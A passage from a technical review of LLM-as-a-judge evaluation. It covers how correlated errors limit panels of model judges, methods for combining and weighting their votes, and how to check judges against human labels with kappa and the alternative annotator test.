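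High agreement among people doesn't rule this problem out. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups of people who rated the SummEval news summaries. The judge's scores correlated with the average of three experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the average of five crowd workers at only 0.03 to 0.07.

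Each crowd worker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the workers weren't rating at random. But the experts' average correlated with the crowd's at only 0.01 to 0.07, so the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, which makes them nearly useless for comparing summarisation systems.

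As the size of the Qwen model increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd workers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. Narayanan doesn't conclude that the crowd workers were careless. The experts also followed a different procedure, with a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

Unclear instructions can lead even well-qualified people to disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and three language-model judges grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All six received the same question, official grading rules and model answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the judges.

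Most of this difference came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. The grading rules don't specify how serious such an omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. Removing answers on which people disagree tends to raise human agreement, but these three also had the same legal omission.

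The published correlations average 0.63 between an examiner and a judge and 0.60 between two examiners, so the judges matched individual examiners about as well as the examiners matched each other. All these figures are imprecise because they are based on only 15 answers.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 judges. None consistently followed the strict examiner's reading of the three disputed answers. The researchers class 22 judges as leaning towards the majority, but only 16 of these had an average score within the majority's range of 6 to 8, and several of the others fell between the two readings.

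A researcher who selected the judges closest to the examiners' average would tend to reject any that followed the strict reading, even though the grading rules allow it. The selected judges would then agree with each other and with most of the examiners on a point that the rules don't settle.

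## What combining several judges adds

Most people who set up a panel want a combined verdict, usually a majority vote or an average, and expect it to be more accurate than one judge's. The classic argument is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. Model judges are usually right more than half the time, but they often make the same mistakes.

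### The jury theorem

If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 98.0% of the time.

When judges are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. A judge with high overall accuracy can still be wrong most of the time on bad outputs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If three judges each caught 25% of wrong outputs independently, a majority vote would catch only 15.6%. Letting any one of them reject an output would catch 58%, but would also reject about 12% of correct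 outputs. AICET found that majority voting helped only marginally and proposes letting a minority of judges veto an output.

### How shared mistakes remove the gain

Researchers calculate error correlation the same way as Zhou and Lin's correlation of misses, but count every mistake a judge makes, not just the false claims it accepts.

A simple model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* shows what this correlation does to a vote. Each item has its own probability, q, that a judge gets it right. Majority voting helps on items where q is above one half and hurts where q is below it. The more the judges' errors correlate, the more items have a q close to 0 or 1, where extra votes change almost nothing. In the model, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the parameters

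a = p × (1/r − 1)

b = (1 − p) × (1/r − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single judge and r is the error correlation. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |

At a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of these judges would be right only about 85% of the time.

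The effective number of votes expresses the same problem as a count. Kohli calculates it with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. The average of n independent votes has 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If k votes have a mean correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of a single vote's. Setting the two fractions equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

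Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 have 9/4.128, or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/0.391, so no panel with that mean correlation can have more than about 2.6.

The count describes the variance of an average but doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose three judges all give the same verdict on a random 40% of items and vote independently on the rest. Their error correlation is 0.4, as in the third row of the table, but their majority is right 85.8% of the time instead of 82.5%.

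### Nine judges on four sets of questions

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each question has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counts the most common label as correct. The judges also chose which answer was better in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

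| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of an independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel roughly matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse on the other three datasets. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, but that hardly explains its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI.

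Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The mean correlation between judges from different families was 0.389, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 for the two from Meta. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

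In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a much larger panel of 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. These counts are slightly lower than Kohli's because the larger panel's errors were more correlated on average (about 0.49 on MNLI, by the formula above).

Kohli's prediction for an independent panel sets too high a standard. It comes from a simulation in which each judge made mistakes at its actual rate but independently of the others. The simulation allowed for three levels of human disagreement, but within each level it treated all questions with the same correct label as equally hard, when some questions are hard for everyone. If people split 51 to 49 between two labels, a majority vote of nine people chosen at random would miss the more common label nearly half the time.

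In Kohli's data, ten human labels per question, drawn at random, were worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws were independent for each question, so the shortfall from ten comes entirely from ambiguous questions. The judges' counts were lower than these, which suggests that they also share mistakes for other reasons. A count well below the panel size isn't enough to show this, because ambiguous questions alone can produce one.

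The low count also appears on RewardBench, so it isn't specific to language inference. Kohli never had the judges apply both objective and holistic criteria to the same outputs, so the results don't show which kind produces more correlated errors. The judges also chose between fixed options in all four tasks, so the results may not apply to scoring long texts.

### Unanimous verdicts

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of these unanimous labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on the questions that divided the judges, 36.9% of which were wrong.

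Some of the panel's errors are debatable. On 51 questions, every judge missed the correct label, and 36 of these questions were in the third of the data where human annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer to these 51 questions, so the panel often agreed with a sizeable minority.

Models can also be unanimously wrong about questions with firmer answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all answered the same 6 of 198 questions wrong in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but were not all wrong on any of 530 mathematics problems. The paper excludes two of the six after inspection and attributes the other four to shared conventions or rules of thumb. In one chemistry question about enthalpy of formation, the models made the same modelling assumption and got the same wrong number. The models were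 answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge that made the same assumption would mark that number as correct.

### Why weighting the votes helped so little

Kohli also tried three kinds of weighted vote. The first weights each judge by its accuracy, measured against the correct labels. The second, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. The third also uses the correct labels, but sets the weights to reduce correlated errors.

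| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to reduce correlated errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between the judges, not the method of combining their verdicts. The results with accuracy weights are weak evidence for this, because the weights could hardly change any verdicts. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If the weights were these accuracies, the four best judges would have had a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five 3.30, so the weights could only break ties. AlphaNLI and RewardBench had no ties, and their weighted and unweighted results are the same.

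Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a way of weighting votes, and on SNLI it would close almost half the gap between the panel and Kohli's independent prediction. But the standard methods of weighting a whole panel added little on these tasks, and weights based on correlations can make a panel worse.

### Asking one judge several times

An easy way to collect several votes is to ask one judge the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult for judges. The error correlation between repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes by the formula for effective votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.32.

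Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The jury theorem doesn't explain this small rise, equivalent to eight pairs, because independent votes that are each right 46.3% of the time would produce a less accurate majority (44.5% with three votes).

When the researchers assumed that judges' errors were independent, their predictions of jury accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. With the beta model described above, the median error fell to 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM. They estimated the correlation from the juries' own votes, so the model describes these juries well but might predict new ones less accurately. Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent votes.

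### When a panel is still useful

The best-known results in favour of panels come from Verga and colleagues, whose three small judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. These are the judges' kappas with human annotators:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
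| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel's large lead over GPT-4 on Natural Questions is partly due to the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink and to ignore wider questions of fact raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

Kohli describes Verga and colleagues as comparing panels with the average individual judge, but the table allows a stricter comparison with the panel's best member. The panel scored higher on two of the three sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lower than Haiku on the third. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance. The reference answers may also have made this task unusually well suited to a panel, because they fill gaps in knowledge that the judges would otherwise share.

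On overall preference, where there was no reference, the panel's ranking of systems had a tau of 0.778 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.730 for the best single judge and 0.667 for GPT-4. If the ranking covered nine systems, which would fit these figures, the panel reversed four of the 36 pairs relative to the human ranking and GPT-4 reversed six.

However, Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which a typical jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

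But you can only choose the best judge if you know which one it is. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel, at 72.0%, was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. In Verga and colleagues' tests, it was Haiku, Command R or GPT-3.5, depending on the task.

Finding the best judge for a new task requires trusted labels, and a small number may not be enough. With 100 labelled items, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is more than the difference between most of Kohli's judges. When labels are scarce, a panel is therefore a reasonable way to protect against picking a poor judge.

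Labels can also improve a panel by showing which judges are redundant. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two of them. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because they made different mistakes. Gains this small may partly reflect chance, since searching through thousands of possible panels favours lucky combinations.

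### Methods that discount correlated judges

Other methods try to correct for correlated judges without labels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect the quality of an output and other features, such as length, that influence many judges at once. For numerical scores, CARE first separates links between particular pairs of judges from factors that affect much of the panel. It then treats the strongest of these factors as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. A second version, for labels and preferences, divides the judges into three roughly independent groups and infers the hidden factors from how their votes coincide.

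With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring sets. Its headline result, a 26.8% reduction in error, is relative to majority voting on the UltraFeedback set. Relative to a simple average of the scores, the reduction was 9%. On labels and preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six sets. But someone without labels wouldn't know which version to use, and the wrong one can do worse than a majority vote. On one preference set, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, a majority vote 62.6%, and the first version 54.3%.

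CARE can correct some errors that judges share. When a response contained only the words "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, even with the true answer in the prompt. CARE reduced this rate to zero. When the response was just "Solution", CARE reduced false acceptances only from 56% to 37%.

CARE's main weakness is its assumption that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If the judges agree mostly because they all prefer long answers, CARE could end up measuring length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this might happen.

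Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead model how pairs of judges vote together. An Ising model represents each judge's tendency to vote yes and each pair's tendency to vote alike. The algorithm estimates the correct label for each item, uses those labels to estimate the tendencies, then revises the labels and repeats. They tested six judges, and Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives later results for ten. The last column shows results for the most accurate Ising model.

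| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 6 | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| | 10 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 6 | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| | 10 | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 6 | 60% | 61% | 68% |
| | 10 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

With ten judges, the Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 percentage points, which Amazon Science reports as a relative improvement of 9% to 14%. These gains are much larger than Kohli found from weighting, but the tasks and judges were different. The published comparisons for CARE and the Ising models leave out the best single judge, so they don't show whether a corrected panel is better than one well-chosen judge.

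Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a method that assumes independence can remain wrong however many judges it combines. Suppose, for example, that 95% of judges vote "relevant" on a relevant passage four times out of five, but only 5% do the rest of the time. On an irrelevant passage, the share voting "relevant" is always 30%. Each judge is then right more than 70% of the time on relevant passages and exactly 70% of the time on irrelevant ones.

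In this example, irrelevant passages always get 30% "relevant" votes, so a passage that gets only 5% must be relevant. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats it as almost certainly irrelevant, and therefore misjudges a fifth of relevant passages, even with a million judges. An Ising model can use the unusual level of agreement to identify these passages, but only if the real judges show such a pattern and there are enough votes to learn it from.

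### What averaging cancels

Averaging several judges cancels out their differences but not the errors they share. Li and colleagues measured the gap between each judge's labels and the mix of labels people gave, and how much that gap varied from item to item. On the three inference tasks, averaging all 32 judges left 34% to 44% of the variance in a typical judge's gap, compared with the 3% it would have left if the judges' gaps were uncorrelated.

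On a holistic criterion, judges often weight an answer's qualities differently. Averaging moderates each judge's priorities, but the result still depends on which judges are on the panel. In the Berlin Wall example, one judge gives detail a weight of 1.5 and conciseness a weight of 0.5, and the other does the reverse. Averaging gives both qualities a weight of 1.0, so the panel is equally likely to choose the detailed answer or the concise one. Adding a third judge with the same weights as the first raises the probability of choosing the detailed answer to 58%.

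Averaging also dilutes a judge's favouritism towards its own outputs. In one of Verga and colleagues' question-answering tests, each judge overrated the model it was based on more than any other. Averaging three judges leaves only a third of that excess. But if all three judges prefer longer answers, averaging does not reduce that preference.

When no single verdict is correct, a panel's votes may be used to estimate how people would divide. Li and colleagues compared the vote shares of 32 judges with the labels of 100 people and found that the panel came about as close to the human shares as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These numbers are higher than the same panel's effective votes for right and wrong answers. A different panel of 32, rating the toxicity of online comments, came only about as close as 1.5 people would.

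On a factual criterion, averaging removes occasional slips, such as when only one judge misreads a date, but not mistakes that every judge makes. Without references, Zhou and Lin's three judges unanimously accepted some false claims as well as some correct ones. Any method that uses only these votes has to give all of those claims the same verdict, however it weights the judges. Giving the judges references avoided this limit because it changed their votes.

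## Setting up, checking and reporting a panel

Judges share many of their errors, so changing what they see or what they have to decide tends to improve a panel more than adding judges does. The right changes depend on the criterion and on what the verdicts are for. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges for measuring AI on occupational tasks, recommends choosing a judge only after settling whether the decision concerns a single response, a whole system or something in between.

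### Objective criteria

If a fact settles the verdict, every judge's prompt should contain that fact. If references are too expensive to obtain for every claim, it makes sense to obtain them for the claims that a majority of judges accept, because these include the errors that all the judges miss.

Narrowing the question also helps. A judge asked "Is this answer accurate?" has to find the claims, check them and decide how serious each error is, while a judge asked "Does the passage give the same opening date as the answer?" only has to compare the dates. But a new wording can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using human labels raised agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. Anyone who rewrites a criterion should therefore compare the new verdicts with known answers as well as with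 each other.

According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Google's guidance on auditing judges suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Evidence is mixed on whether separate prompts make verdicts more accurate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking rubric items in batches saves effort but makes judges somewhat less accurate. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, applying a whole rubric at once to chemistry answers changed three judges' accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 percentage points compared with using one prompt per criterion, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

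Planting errors is an easy way to test a panel, because whoever plants an error knows the right verdict. The test set should also include harmless changes, such as a reworded sentence, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every error. Some of the errors should be as subtle as the ones models make.

Even a perfect result leaves a judge's true catch rate uncertain when few errors were planted. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) tested judges at MagicSchool, a maker of AI software for schools, on 12 to 79 severe failures per criterion, and the judges' final versions caught all of them. If a judge catches all n errors, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 0.025^(1/n). This limit is 73.5% for 12 errors and 95.4% for 79. Raising it to 99% would take about 370 errors.

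### Holistic criteria

A planted fact can't show which of two good answers is better, so a panel that rates overall quality needs to be checked against the people whose preferences it should predict. Experts and ordinary users may want different things, and so may different groups of users. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could stand in for a human rater on the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the raters were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, while the other three failed among Latinx raters. A model is more likely to fail by chance in 13 tests than in one, but the pooled result couldn't have revealed the failures among Latinx raters.

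The panel's designers also have to decide how much weight to give each quality. They can state this in the rubric ("a factual error outweighs any advantage in style") or fit the weights to choices the target group has made.

Pairs of answers that differ only in formatting show how much formatting sways a judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. Countermeasures raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement score by up to 11.5 percentage points but produced no clear gain for GPT-4o or Gemini Pro.

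An average of 3 out of 5 can come from judges who all gave a 3 or from judges split between 1 and 5. Publishing the vote counts with the average shows which happened. Reading the judges' reasons in a sample of split cases helps show whether they had different priorities or one of them made a factual mistake.

### Choosing a scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language-model judges and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. The researchers compared the judges' average score with the students' using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores consistently higher. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0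 to 100 scale.

This is modest support for the shortest scale. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for 0.853 runs from about 0.80 to 0.89, but the differences between scales are probably more precise than that suggests because the scales were tested on the same items. The scale from 0 to 5 did best on four of the six benchmarks that supplied the items. Agreement varied much more between benchmarks (from 0.52 to 0.91 on that scale) than between scales.

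Using the same scale throughout a study probably matters more than which scale is chosen. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. A judge's scores agreed closely across scales for toxicity (0.95 on average) but less well for MT-Bench answers (0.74), so 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 are not interchangeable on open-ended tasks.

The study also gives good reason to report reliability separately for each task. The reliability of the judges' average score was 0.944 over all 150 items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on news summaries. For people, it was 0.899 and 0.930 on those two tasks. Part of the gap arises because the study averaged scores from 12 people but only six judges, and averaging more raters gives a steadier score. Six people would still have reached about 0.82 and 0.87.

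### A check sample with human labels

Planted errors and matched pairs don't show how a panel performs on ordinary outputs. For that, people have to label a sample of them.

The labellers need to be able to tell whether an answer meets the criterion. For factual accuracy, they usually need references as much as the judges do. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, at least two annotators who could see the reference answer labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched the resulting labels 92.7% of the time. For a holistic criterion, the labellers should come from the target group. For both kinds of criterion, at least two people should label some of the same items independently, because otherwise there is no human agreement to compare the judges with.

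*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends checking the judge on a random sample with at least 30 human labels per condition, and tuning it on other data. A prompt tuned on the check sample will look better on that sample than it really is. If 2% of answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will include only about four bad ones. Labelling extra answers that at least one judge marked as failing gives more bad answers to examine, as long as the analysis weights each group by its real share of all answers.

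The labels can also correct the panel's average score. Suppose a panel gives 1,000 answers an average of 7.8, and on the 50 that people also scored, it averages 0.6 higher than they do. The corrected average is 7.2. If judge scores far outnumber human scores, n human scores with this correction can be as informative as up to about n / (1 − r²) without it, where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. An r² of 0.5 doubles the effective number of human scores, but an r² of 0.2 adds only a quarter. When r² is below 0.2, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises improving the judge or using the human scores alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses similar reasoning to plan how many human reviews a study needs, and says researchers don't typically justify that number.

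The right statistic depends on the form of the verdict:

| Verdict | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | The four counts of matching and conflicting verdicts |
| Ordered score | Quadratic-weighted kappa, or alpha with its distance function | The average difference between judge and human scores |
| Better of two answers | Kappa, with ties as a third label | How often swapping the order changes the verdict |
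| Ranking of systems | Kendall's tau-b | An interval from resampling the questions |

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge matched the experts' scores exactly on only 66.7% of items for one five-level criterion, but it came within one level on 98.5%, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. Exact agreement alone would have made the judge seem much less reliable than it was.

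The four counts matter because errors often run in one direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the three judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the rubric items the experts marked as violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those they marked as satisfied. A single kappa would not show that these judges were much stricter than the experts.

### How precise a kappa is

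Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of items, and chance alone would produce 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.60. If p is the observed agreement, e the expected agreement and n the number of items, then

standard error of kappa ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / n) / (1 − e)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

| Items | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 ± 0.22 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
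| 100 | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 800 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

With 50 items, the true value could be anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many items.

The confidence interval for kappa is even wider when most items get the same label. If two raters agree on 90% of 200 items but expected agreement is 87%, kappa is 0.23 ± 0.32. The formula is only rough in such cases, because it treats expected agreement as known. It also assumes that the items are independent. A better method is to resample the items many times, keeping all the answers to the same question together, and recalculate kappa each time.

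Published checks are often this imprecise. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compared the majority verdict of three judges with that of three experts on 100 overall preferences. The two verdicts agreed 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30 ± 0.20. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models hold their position under attack. Two people labelled the same 30 items with a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's kappas with people on those items were 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases. That may be right, but the interval for the kappa between the two people runs from about 0.07 to 0.72 if the agreement expected by chance was one half.

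### The alternative annotator test

Even a precise kappa doesn't determine whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and calculates, for each item, how well the judge matches the remaining people and how well the excluded person does.
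3. The judge wins an item if it matches the others at least as well as the excluded person does, and the person wins if the reverse is true. Both win when they tie.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share of wins is greater than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
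5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge and the first two people pass an answer, and a third person fails it. If we set aside the third person, the judge matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. If we instead set aside the first person, the judge and that person each match one of the remaining two, so both win.

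The margin can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items, the judge does better than the excluded person on 15, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count as wins for both, so the judge's share of wins is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. The judge succeeds with a margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.01) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.2). A pass can therefore mean that the judge is somewhat worse than a person but cheap enough to be worth using. Nearly every model that Calderon and colleagues examined passed with margins above 0.3 and failed with margins below 0.05.

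They tested six models on ten data sets. On each of nine data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. Results also differed between criteria. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on criteria about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

A judge can also pass the test while barely distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. On news summaries, Mistral v3 passed only on consistency with the source. People gave the top score on that criterion 89% of the time, and Mistral's scores were similarly skewed. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would probably have passed too. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that reweights rare labels.

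The procedure assumes that the annotators' collective verdict is the right standard. Weak or careless annotators make the test easier for a judge to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want every report to include how much the annotators agree with each other. On a factual criterion, a judge can also pass by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which was not the case in 11 of the 20 data sets that Omar and colleagues collected. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the resulting increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably below 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, alpha must reliably stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

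Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set with one standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Some of that increase may be luck, because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the results. On a set of images with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then little agreement for a judge to preserve.

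### Fewer false alarms at a school-software company

MagicSchool's experience shows how hard it can be to tell which part of a set-up helped. The company ran 21 automated evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Analysts received far too many false alarms, and a second judge failed to confirm 94% of about 140,000 reported failures. When a vendor upgraded the judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers hadn't become worse.

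Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

- Sixteen of the evaluators now ran the same judge three to five times on each answer and failed it only if every run did.
- The team chose a judge model for each evaluator from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Most rubrics became softer, so that a doubtful case, an isolated lapse or one item on a checklist no longer counted as a failure.

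On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The panels account for only part of the 98% drop in flags, because the team also changed the models and rubrics. Five evaluators ended up with a single run, including one for reading level that went from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none. In an early trial on three of the 21 evaluators, moving from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40%.

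Requiring several runs to agree can remove flags but, apart from random variation, can't add any. So it can't explain why correct flags increased, or why the mathematics evaluator caught 100% of its planted errors after the changes, up from 73%. Rohlfs and colleagues' records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause of the gain in precision.

The 49% also needs some caution because the team tuned the evaluators on the same cases it used to measure them. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Nobody labelled the unflagged cases, so the number of less severe failures that the new set-up misses is unknown.

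A rule that fails an answer only when every run fails it suits a company with too few analysts and too many false alarms. It is risky where a missed error could have serious consequences. If a judge flags a bad answer 90% of the time and its runs are independent, all five of five runs will flag it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs are usually highly correlated, so the actual drop in detection is smaller, but measuring it requires planted errors. When judges are lenient, AICET's rule of letting a minority reject an answer makes more sense.

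### What to report for each criterion

- The decision that the verdicts support, and whether it concerns single answers or whole systems.
- The exact wording and scale, and any reference or source that the judges received.
- The judge models, their versions and settings, and the rule for combining verdicts, including how it treats ties and unreadable responses.
- Who labelled the check sample, what they could see, how many items they labelled and how the researchers chose them.
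- Agreement between judges, between judges and people, and between people, using the same statistic and with confidence intervals.
- The direction of the errors, including how many planted errors the panel missed and how many good answers it rejected.
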